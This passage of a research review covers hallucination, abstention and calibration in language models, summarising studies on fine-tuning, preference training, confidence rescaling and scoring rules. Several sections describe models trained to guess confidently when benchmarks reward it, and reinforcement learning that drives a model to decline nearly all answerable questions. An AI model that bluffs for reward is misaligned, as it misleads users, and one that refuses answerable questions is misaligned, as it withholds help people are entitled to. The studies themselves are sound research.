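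In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation against the alternative that new facts interfere with similar facts the model already stores. They taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B the countries of invented places. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both kinds were equally unfamiliar and the model had to answer for both, so a general habit of answering should have reduced accuracy by similar amounts. With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points when the new places had realistic names, but by at most 4 points when they had codes. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece seems to make the model more likely to place Milan there too.

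The loss of accuracy also grew steadily with similarity. With 10,000 new facts, accuracy fell by 2.1 points for codes, 3.8 and 7.2 points for two kinds of hybrid, and 10.3 points for realistic names.

Kaplan and colleagues prevented most of the forgetting by penalising the model when its output probabilities drifted from those of an earlier snapshot. In a version of Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the penalty reduced the loss of accuracy from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts.

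This is good evidence that interference causes much of the forgetting, though it does not entirely rule out a learned habit. A model could learn to answer freely about codes without extending the habit to ordinary names. The result also does not refute the blind-guess hypothesis, which concerns questions the model could not already answer, because Kaplan and colleagues measured errors on questions it had previously answered correctly.

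### Training abstention without right answers

R-Tuning and Gekhman and colleagues' relabelling both require right answers to the training questions. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version of R-Tuning that sorts the questions without using right answers. They sampled ten answers to each question, measured the entropy of those answers, and marked the half of the questions with higher entropy "unsure". This version usually ranked right answers above wrong ones at least as well as the original, but its training targets still included the right answers.

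Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, removed the right answers altogether. Their method has four steps:

1. The model answers each training question, and the researchers record the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.
2. For the questions with the lowest averages, the target becomes "I'm not sure."
3. For the others, the target is the model's own answer, right or wrong.
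4. The researchers fine-tune the model on these targets.

They compared this with an R-Tuning-style method that used right answers to decide where the model should abstain. They tried to make both methods answer about the same share of 700 test questions. The error rates below are shares of the answers given, as judged by a separate model:

| Model | Errors before training | Errors, trained with right answers | Errors, trained with own confidence | Questions answered, own confidence |
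|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71% | 40% | 39% | 19% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59% | 21% | 17% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 15% | 16% | 38% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 76% | 32% | 29% | 8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66% | 22% | 19% | 9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 58% | 21% | 18% | 19% |

Asaria and colleagues found no statistically detectable difference between the two methods for any model, but this doesn't show that the methods are equally good. Qwen3 1.7B answered only about 56 questions, too few to reveal a modest difference.

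Both methods also lost many right answers. Per 100 questions, Llama 3.1 8B's right answers fell from about 55 before training to about 32 afterwards, while its wrong answers fell from about 45 to 6. In a smaller test, giving low-confidence questions extra weight in training without teaching the model to abstain did not change the error rate. The improvement therefore seems to come from abstaining on those questions, not from extra training on them.

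The method's main limitation is that it misses confident errors. Asaria and colleagues report that the model still answered 36% of all questions wrongly, with too much confidence for the method to catch the error. This figure must come from a much looser threshold than the one in the table, where no model answered more than about 7% of all questions wrongly. The method may also entrench such errors, because it trains the model to repeat its own confident answers, including the false ones.

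### When further training changes the default

A model that has learned to abstain can do so less often after further fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. Afterwards, the model was much less likely to reply that it didn't know the answer. Yet a probe trained on the original model's activations could still separate answerable questions from ones with false premises when applied to the fine-tuned model's activations. Just 60 training steps on examples of refusal restored much of the lost behaviour.

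The researchers conclude that fine-tuning damaged the expression of ignorance, not the signal behind it. The probe result supports this only weakly, since recognising a false premise is not the same as recognising missing knowledge. The quick recovery is also ambiguous, since 60 steps might be enough to teach a new habit of refusing.

The rewards used in reinforcement learning can teach a model to stop abstaining. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on maths problems with a reward of 1 for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess could never score worse than an abstention. On three sets of unanswerable questions, the trained models refused at most 16%, and usually close to none. In one problem, the researchers had removed the information needed to work out how many numbers were on a blackboard.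 A trained model assumed that there were 18 and calculated an answer.

They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the models for declining those. The three larger models, with 7–8 billion parameters, now refused 70–99% of the unanswerable questions, including factual ones unlike anything in the training data. A maths model with 1.5 billion parameters improved much less. Accuracy on solvable problems usually fell by no more than five points. But the reward for declining a solvable problem was still zero, so the models had no incentive to say when one was too hard for them.

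Abstention does not always carry over well to other subjects. In *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), models learned to abstain on questions about dates and periods. The abstention they learned through ordinary fine-tuning carried over only partly to other kinds of question, and reinforcement learning made the models overconfident on those questions.

Evidence from larger models is less direct. *AbstentionBench* (2025) compared 32- and 70-billion-parameter reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. The reasoning models were more accurate but worse at abstaining, and letting the smaller one reason longer strengthened both effects. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) made a similar comparison and also traced weaker abstention to reasoning training. The blind-guess hypothesis would predict this if nearly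 every training problem rewarded a definite answer, but neither study varied the unfamiliar examples to test that explanation. Size alone does not seem to solve the problem. *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that larger models were not consistently more reliable at abstaining, and that a 3-billion-parameter model trained to abstain could match or beat much larger ones.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent test of the idea that a few examples set the default, reported in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They estimated how much each fine-tuning example affects abstention, used the estimates to select 2.5% of the data, and rewrote only the responses in those examples. One selected question asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the original response compared them. Rewriting the selected responses as abstentions made models decline more unanswerable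 questions, and rewriting them as answers made models decline fewer. The same changes to randomly chosen examples had much smaller effects, as Kang and colleagues' results with random labels would suggest. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had no consistent effect.

Luo and colleagues worked with four models of 1–7 billion parameters. They selected examples for their effect on unanswerable questions, not for each model's missing knowledge. No one yet seems to have run a controlled version of the original Llama 2 experiments on a much larger model.

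## How post-training makes errors more confident

Post-training sets a model's default reply and also changes the probabilities behind each reply. OpenAI reported an early case when it released GPT-4 in 2023. The base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions roughly matched its accuracy, but they matched much less closely after post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a general pattern in which calibration deteriorates even when accuracy improves, and attributes it to developers training for accuracy and seldom measuring calibration.

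### Confident errors before and after post-training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, counted the errors that would pass a strict confidence filter. They put 22,267 factual questions to five open models with 7–14 billion parameters, each in a base and a post-trained version. About 12,500 questions came from PopQA, whose subjects range from famous to obscure, and the rest from TriviaQA. Every model chose the most likely token at each step. An answer's confidence was the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and an error counted as confident at 0.95 or higher.

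| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Share of confident answers that were wrong, base | Share of confident answers that were wrong, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

After post-training, confident errors were 10 to 35 times as common, and confident right answers only about 2 to 4 times as common, so a high score became a less reliable sign that an answer was right. In the base models, 96–97% of answers scored at 0.95 or above were right, as good calibration requires. In the post-trained models, 74–89% were right.

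The direction of the change is more certain than its size. For Qwen3 8B, other tables in the paper show a rise from 92 to 924, which is tenfold rather than 35-fold. Faulty grading is unlikely to explain the errors. Two people checked 500 of them without knowing which model had produced each one, and confirmed that 493 were false.

Many of these errors were also stable. The researchers resampled confident errors ten times at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. Mistral 7B repeated the same false answer 68.4% of the time, and Qwen3 8B 72.3%. At a temperature of 1, repetition fell to 44% and 50%, but the models mostly switched to different wrong answers, and the right answer still appeared only 11–12% of the time.

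Post-training weakens error detectors that rely on disagreement among samples. One such detector, semantic entropy, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models and 0.51 in post-trained ones. Part of the drop may come from how the answers were selected. In a related test restricted to confident answers, which leave little disagreement to measure, agreement among samples had an AUROC of 0.52–0.54. If the 0.51 also comes from confident answers alone, it is not directly comparable with the base models' 0.78.

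### Accuracy, length and wording

Lower accuracy explains little of the increase in confident errors. In the main comparison, post-training lowered accuracy by 8–11 percentage points, so there were more errors that could be confident. Qwen3 8B made about 12,000 errors before post-training and 13,800 after. If the share that were confident had stayed at 0.4%, the number of confident errors would have risen from 50 to 57.

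The fall in accuracy is doubtful, because the paper's breakdown by dataset shows accuracy rising, for example from 28.5% to 38.2% for Mistral 7B on PopQA. Confident errors increased in both sets of figures. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* also found better accuracy but worse calibration in all six open models it tested (4–70 billion parameters).

Reply length is a more serious problem for the confidence measure. Suppose a model gives a one-token name a probability of 0.7. If it replies with the name alone, its confidence is 0.7. If it puts the name in a ten-token sentence whose other nine tokens each have a probability of 0.99, the geometric mean is 0.96 and the answer counts as confident. Less predictable wording lowers the measured confidence. If the name has a probability of 0.99 and the other nine tokens each have a probability of 0.8, the mean is only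 0.82.

Both effects could matter after post-training. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that post-training narrows a model's choice of next token partly by steering it towards stylistic words, to a degree that depends on the training recipe and the model's size. In one family of Mistral models that Huang and colleagues tested, fine-tuning on example conversations appeared to cut confident errors from 186 to 13 at a confidence threshold of 0.95. The fine-tuned model wrote full sentences where the base model had given short names, and the varied wording lowered its confidence scores. At a threshold of 0.80, it made slightly more confident errors than the base model (1,473 compared with 1,341).

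A better comparison uses Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Its answers averaged about three tokens throughout:

| Stage | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong | Entropy of the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4% | 3.63 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 258 | 8% | 2.82 |
| Preference training | 621 | 12% | 2.15 |
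| Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 852 | 13% | 1.94 |

Length hardly changed, so it cannot explain the rise. The fall in the first token's entropy is further evidence that the model's choices became more concentrated, because that token usually determines the name in a short answer.

Another way to avoid the problem is to ignore token probabilities. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 replies to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share of the replies as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and reply style, base models that answered without reasoning first were nearly always well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually overconfident.

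Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three stages of a Mistral 7B model. The base model and the version fine-tuned on examples were both better calibrated than the version with preference training. They attribute this to the training loss, since pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning minimise cross-entropy, which discourages miscalibration, while preference training and reinforcement learning use other objectives that may not discourage it.

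### Chat format and changed weights

Users normally reach a post-trained model through a chat format that marks user and assistant turns. To separate the format's effect from that of the weight changes, Huang and colleagues also gave post-trained models a plain prompt containing only the question and a space for the answer. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format | Share of the rise that remains with a plain prompt |
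|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 | 15% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 | 34% |

The changed weights clearly contribute to the overconfidence, since confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models when the post-trained models received a plain prompt. Huang and colleagues conclude that the weights account for most of the overconfidence, but in two of the three models, most of the increase appeared only with the chat format. The comparison with the base models is also imperfect because their prompt included two solved examples and the plain prompt had none.

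*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* gives stronger evidence that changes to the weights cause overconfidence. It used multiple-choice questions and measured confidence from the probabilities of the option letters, so reply length did not affect the results. Post-training raised expected calibration error by an average of 13.1 percentage points without the chat format, and adding the format raised it by only another 2.7 points. The format may matter more when a model has to write its own answer. Its effect also comes partly from post-training, which teaches the model to behave as the assistant in a chat.

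### Inside the network

Huang and colleagues used the logit lens to see where in the network the confidence arises. It takes the activations at an intermediate layer, applies the calculation that normally follows the last layer, and shows which token the model would favour if it stopped there.

When the post-trained Mistral 7B made a confident error, the raw scores of the two leading tokens stayed within about 0.3 of each other through the first 85% of the layers. The gap then grew to more than 4 within three layers. A gap of 4 makes the leading token about 55 times as likely as the runner-up. The gap grew in almost the same way for confident right answers and for the base model's few confident errors. Post-training therefore seems to make this late widening, which already occurs in the base model, much more common.

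In the post-trained model's confident errors, the right answer was rarely a close second. Its first token ranked first in only 3.8% of these errors, and its median rank was 6 on TriviaQA and 42 on the more obscure PopQA questions. For some well-known facts, the right answer ranked near the top partway through the network and then dropped. Asked where the Battle of Waterloo took place, Qwen3 8B answered "France" with 0.989 confidence. "Belgium" ranked second halfway through the network and 18th just before the last layer.

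The researchers' own probes suggest that confident errors can be detected early, although the researchers infer the opposite from the matching paths. On 4,000 confident answers, half of them wrong, probes on activations from the middle of the network onwards had AUROCs of 0.75–0.81, and preference training barely changed this. The logit lens can miss information that the activations carry in another form, because it shows only what the final calculation would turn into words. After post-training, the activations still contain a signal of likely error, but the confidence score no longer reflects it well.

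### Why preference training rewards certainty

Human preferences and reward model scores may be part of the cause. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) for the finding that reward models often give higher scores to highly confident replies, whether or not they are right. Reinforcement learning against such a reward model then trains the language model to be overconfident.

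*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how a reward model made by the OpenAssistant project scored answers. Plain answers scored highest, averaging 4.03, compared with 0.82 for answers with added words of certainty and −1.86 for hedged answers. People relied on plain answers nearly as often as emphatic ones (86% and 89% of the time), but relied on hedged answers only 10% of the time.

The training objective can add to the problem. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, without a separate reward model. For each pair it minimises

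$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen reply, $y_l$ the rejected one, π the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy from before training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The margin Δ starts at zero and grows as the model's probability for the chosen reply, relative to the rejected one, rises above the frozen copy's.

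The pressure to widen the margin is proportional to σ(−βΔ), which falls from 0.5 when βΔ is 0 to 0.12 when it is 2 and 0.02 when it is 4, but never reaches zero. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss therefore keeps pushing the margin up, even for a pair about a fact the model has not learned. The loss does not depend on whether the chosen reply is true.

This pressure has a limit if raters disagree. If 70% of them prefer one reply and 30% the other, the average loss is lowest when βΔ is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and a wider margin increases the loss. With only one label for each pair, a flexible model has no such limit. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) attributes overconfidence to a related effect, in which a model concentrates on the preferred reply and neglects alternatives that could be correct. DPO had the worst calibration of the methods the paper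 compared.

The proof concerns whole replies to training prompts, so it does not by itself predict confidence on new factual questions. Huang and colleagues provide some evidence on this by training an already post-trained version of Mistral 7B for up to ten passes through 3,000 preference pairs. The gap between the model's top two candidates for the first token grew from 3.61 after one pass to 4.51 after ten. Confident errors rose from 1,630 to a peak of 2,409 after eight passes, and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9% by the tenth.

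### Limiting the margin

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to stop rewarding a wider margin once it reaches a ceiling. They replace βΔ in the loss with the smaller of βΔ and

$$M_{\max} = M_0 \exp\!\left(-\gamma\,\frac{H_{\text{ref}}}{\ln |V|}\right)$$

where $H_{\text{ref}}$ is the entropy of the frozen copy's first token and |*V*| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With their settings of $M_0$ = 3.8 and γ = 1, the ceiling is 3.8 when the frozen copy is certain of the first token and 1.4 when it considers every token equally likely. Above the ceiling, the pair exerts no further pressure. The method thus uses the earlier model's uncertainty to limit how strongly training can favour a reply.

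After eight passes, the model with the ceiling made 1,559 confident errors, 35.3% fewer than the 2,409 under standard DPO, and its accuracy stayed at 47.6%. But eight passes is a deliberate stress test, and after one pass the reduction was only 2.4%. The ceiling also made no useful difference to Qwen3 8B, whose margin grew little under standard DPO.

The method mainly keeps overconfidence from getting worse. In the best result with the ceiling, ten passes of this extra training reduced Mistral 7B's confident errors by only about 8%, from 1,615 to 1,480, still far above the base model's 63 to 97. Testing the ceiling throughout post-training, starting from a base model, would show more clearly how much overconfidence it can prevent.

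### Rescaling confidence after training

If post-training makes every answer look more certain by a similar amount, a simple correction might be enough. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tried one on a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model's probabilities were badly calibrated, but sampling at a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three sets of questions.

Temperature scaling divides the raw scores by a number, the temperature, before the model converts them to probabilities. Suppose two options have scores 4 apart, so the leading one has a probability of 98%. At a temperature of 2.5, the gap shrinks to 1.6 and the probability falls to 83%. The correction changes the model's confidence, but the same option still leads.

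Such a rescaling could lower the confidence of many of the confident errors in *The Alignment Paradox* without correcting them. About a quarter of Mistral 7B's confident answers were wrong. Relabelling all of its confident answers as 75% confident would make them calibrated on average, but a filter that required higher confidence would then reject them all, including the three quarters that were right. Rescaling barely changes how answers rank by confidence, so it cannot separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

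The counts of confident errors do not show how much of the ranking of answers by confidence post-training destroys, because the share of answers with at least 0.95 confidence also grew, from 7% in the Tülu 3 base model to 28% after the last stage. Lower-ranked answers are normally less reliable, so including more of them would probably have raised the error rate at that confidence level even if the ranking had stayed the same. Comparing error rates among the most confident 28% of each model's answers would separate the two effects.

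Within the confident group, the ranking was weak but better than chance. Mistral 7B got 74.6% of its confident answers right. Dropping the least confident fifth of these answers raised its accuracy to 77.7%, and Qwen3 8B's from 73.8% to 79.3%.

Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting a single temperature cannot fix. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, addressed this by training a small added component to predict a separate temperature for each token. This improved calibration by 10–50% or more over earlier correction methods on three benchmarks. Neither kind of temperature adjustment necessarily changes how certain a reply sounds. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that models still preferred emphatic phrases to hedges at the highest temperatures tested.

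### Training models to reason

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually rewards correct final answers. In Tülu 3, a final training stage of this kind raised the number of confident errors by 37%, from 621 to 852. Those errors were in short factual answers, however, and the effect on confidence is more complicated when a model writes out its reasoning.

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained three versions of Qwen2.5 7B on the same mathematics problems. One learned from a stronger model's correct solutions, another from rewards for correct final answers, and the third from on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the stronger model's probabilities for each token. They measured confidence by how concentrated the next-token probabilities were.

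Researchers tested whether a model's confidence before any reasoning predicted which problems it would solve, counting a problem as solved if the model's most common answer over many attempts was correct. They then tested whether the most common answer would be correct more often if they counted only the 10% of attempts with the highest confidence over the complete solution.

| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all attempts vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% vote |
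|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Fine-tuned on solutions | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

With reinforcement learning, confidence before reasoning tended to be higher on problems that the model failed, but confidence after reasoning was the best guide to which attempts to trust. Right and wrong attempts started with similar confidence, which became higher in the right ones once the model had committed to an approach. With distillation, confidence became higher in wrong attempts later in the solution.

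These results do not contradict the rise in confident errors on factual questions. A model can be overconfident overall and still correctly rank one attempt above another. It can also check its work as it solves a math problem, but it cannot work out a person's birthday by reasoning if it never learned the date. Li and colleagues studied only mathematics and one 7-billion-parameter model, so the pattern may differ for other tasks or models.

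Reasoning can even make a model underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues found that when base models reasoned through school mathematics problems, their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. If 30 of 50 attempts agree, the measured confidence is 60%, even if such answers are right nearly every time. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on these problems, but overconfident on harder ones. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model is calibrated when it can predict, before writing, how its answers will be distributed. Reasoning is useful because it leads to answers the model could not have predicted at the start, so this condition no longer holds.

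Confidence and willingness to abstain can also change separately. Shi, Zhao and Song's experiments and *AbstentionBench* both linked reasoning training to fewer abstentions. Li and colleagues' results suggest that models can still have a useful uncertainty signal after such training, at least once they have finished reasoning. Measuring confidence and abstentions in the same models before and after reasoning training could show whether they abstain less because the signal gets worse or because training never rewards using it.

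### Larger models

The evidence on the effect of model size is mixed. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Qwen3 14B made more confident errors than Qwen3 8B, but the two models are close in size. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compared a small and a large model from each of three families. Post-training and the chat format together raised expected calibration error by 0.10 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.05 for Llama 3.1 70B. The larger Qwen and Gemma models also lost at most half as much calibration as the smaller ones.

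*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), an early test of GPT-4, also gives some reason for optimism. On medical licensing questions, GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability. This comparison between two generations of model does not isolate the effect of post-training, and multiple-choice medical questions are easier to score than open questions about obscure facts. No comparable before-and-after test of a 2026 frontier model appears to be public, so the tenfold to 35-fold increases should not be taken as estimates for current leading chatbots.

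## Deciding when to abstain

The best confidence threshold for answering depends on how much a wrong answer costs. Suppose a test awards 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −*L* for a wrong answer. A model with a probability *p* of being right earns, on average,

$$p - L(1-p)$$

for answering. This beats the 0 points for abstaining whenever

$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

| Penalty for an error (*L*) | Threshold (*t*) | Average score for answering at 60% confidence | Better choice at 60% |
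|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | Abstain |

C. K. Chow published a rule of this kind in 1970 for recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. The 60% threshold in Kang and colleagues' experiments on Llama 2 follows from the same rule, with *L* = 1.5. A test can also set the threshold by giving one point for a correct answer, *t* points for an abstention and none for an error. If *t* is 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The right penalty depends on how the model is used. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented acronym does less harm than a false statement about how much weight a lift can carry.

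Following the rule perfectly still causes false abstentions. Suppose a calibrated model is 60% sure of each of 100 answers. With a penalty of 3, it should decline all 100 questions, because answering them would earn 60 − 120 = −60 points. It then gives up 60 right answers to avoid 40 wrong ones. A large number of false abstentions therefore doesn't prove that the model made bad decisions.

The rule needs the true probability of being right, which nobody knows, so a system has to use some measure of confidence instead. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, calculated the score when that measure is the model's stated confidence, *s*. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer scores *s* and a wrong one scores *s* + ln(1 − *s*). An error at 90% confidence therefore loses 1.4 points, and one at 99% loses 3.6. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, all twelve models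 they tested had a negative average score, so someone who followed the models' stated confidence would have done worse than someone who ignored every answer.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly, so an error and "I don't know" both score zero. Because errors carry no penalty, the confidence threshold for answering is also zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best reply under this grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. This is because the number of plausible answers is finite and at least one would be marked correct, so some answer always has a chance of scoring.

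*Measuring short-form factuality* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. It describes an ideal model as one that gets as many questions right as possible and does not attempt those it is unsure about. Kalai and colleagues note that accuracy alone often serves as the headline result anyway. They ran two OpenAI models on all 4,326 questions:

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
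|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Right when told never to abstain | 21.8% | 20.2% |

In the ordinary test, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, with about 200 more right answers, but it also gave about 2,400 more wrong ones. Any penalty above roughly 0.08 points per error would therefore reverse their ranking. When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy in the ordinary test came from abstaining more often. Abstaining reduced its right answers by about 6 per 100 questions and its wrong answers by about 56.

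Most popular benchmarks would rank the two models in the same order as accuracy does. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential ones and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even WildBench's marking guide gives 3 or 4 points out of 10 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains factual errors, so an invented answer could score higher than "I don't know".

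Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, training methods and models by benchmark scores, and so end up selecting for guessing. This is plausible, but their experiments test models and scoring rules and don't show how strongly benchmarks influence developers.

### Telling models the scoring rule

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule with each question, so that a model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. In February 2026 they tested this on SimpleQA with four frontier models. Each prompt gave the credit for abstaining as 0%, 50%, 75% or 90%, which corresponds to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer.

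They also tried a simple consistency check, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. Like semantic entropy, this check can miss errors that the model repeats.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Same, with check | Score at penalty 1, no rule stated | Score at penalty 1, rule stated | Same, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
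| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy when no rule was stated, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. With the rule stated, the check raised every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, where abstaining is pointless, the model instead chose the better of its two answers.

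The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, and stating a penalty of 1 improved all four scores even without the check. But at penalties of 3 and 9, every model without the check scored below zero, so it would have done better by always abstaining. A negative score at a threshold of 90% means that fewer than 90% of the answers given were right. Kalai and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence. The models might instead have had reasonable confidence but failed to compare it with the threshold, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the scores alone.

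### Abstaining without following the threshold

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tried to separate them by listing what a model needs in order to follow a stated threshold:

1. Abstaining must be an available reply.
2. The model must apply the threshold to a probability of being right.
3. The model must have a usable estimate of that probability and must use it.

Naming the abstaining reply in the prompt helps only with the first requirement. Moon measured the effect of this alone on 12 checkpoints of open models with 3–8 billion parameters, taken from three stages of post-training in each of four model families. The prompts used Kalai and colleagues' wording on 500 trivia questions, with or without an added line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

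| Average share of questions declined | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should increase abstention, but it lowered it by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 points without it. Rates above 90% leave little room for an increase, but four other models declined only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and raising the threshold increased their abstention by at most 3.4 points.

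A model that declined 91% of questions at random would have the same abstention rate without using any measure of uncertainty. The rate also doesn't show how many correct answers are lost when the model abstains. With the added line and a 50% threshold, the final version of OLMo 3 7B declined 483 of the 500 questions. When told to guess, it got 32% of those 483 right, so abstaining lost about 155 correct answers.

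Moon tested the second requirement in two ways. If a model declines a question at one threshold and its confidence stays fixed, it should also decline that question at every higher threshold. Without the added line, the checkpoints broke this rule on 13.5% of questions on average, and one checkpoint broke it on 40%. This is not conclusive, because stating a threshold could itself change a model's confidence.

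In the other test, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct so the model didn't have to estimate it, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where following the rule exactly scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the checkpoints averaged 0.037, so poor self-knowledge can't fully explain the failure to follow the threshold. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 did better, scoring 0.46 and 0.31, but with the added line their abstention rates on ordinary questions still rose by only about 3 points between the 50% and 90% thresholds.

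The evidence on the third requirement is unclear. On average, the checkpoints withheld more correct answers than a P(True) filter would have at the same coverage, but the size of this difference depended on how Moon graded replies and handled answers that changed between prompts.

Wording had a larger effect than the threshold. Two paraphrases of the 75% rule led to abstention rates of 10% and 35%, and telling the models they could say "I don't know", with no threshold, led to a rate of 55%. These results come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters. The frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment did respond to the threshold, though not enough to earn a positive score at the higher penalties.

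### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also use the scoring rule as a reward in reinforcement learning. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can teach a model to decline every question, even those it can answer.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of its training questions and a 20% chance on the other half. With a penalty of 4.5 points for a wrong answer, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 82%. Answering earns an average of 0.45 points on an easy question and loses an average of 3.4 on a hard one, so the model should answer only the easy half. But its decision to answer depends partly on a general tendency that applies to all questions. Losses on the hard questions lower this tendency more than gains on the easy ones raise it, so the model starts to decline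 both kinds of question.

Once the model rarely answers, it is slow to recover. The training update from the reward is proportional to σ(1 − σ), where σ is the model's probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and 0.00002 when it answers once in 50,000 questions. Developers normally penalize the model for moving too far from its starting version, which should bring it back, but Che and colleagues prove that the update from this penalty contains the same factor, so it shrinks too. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, which looks like progress on a training chart.

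They tested this on Qwen2.5 1.5B with a mixture of questions chosen so that answering everything would lose points. On 500 new questions that the model could usually answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so nearly all of these abstentions were on questions it could answer correctly. Removing the reward signal from the hard questions prevented this drop in all three runs.

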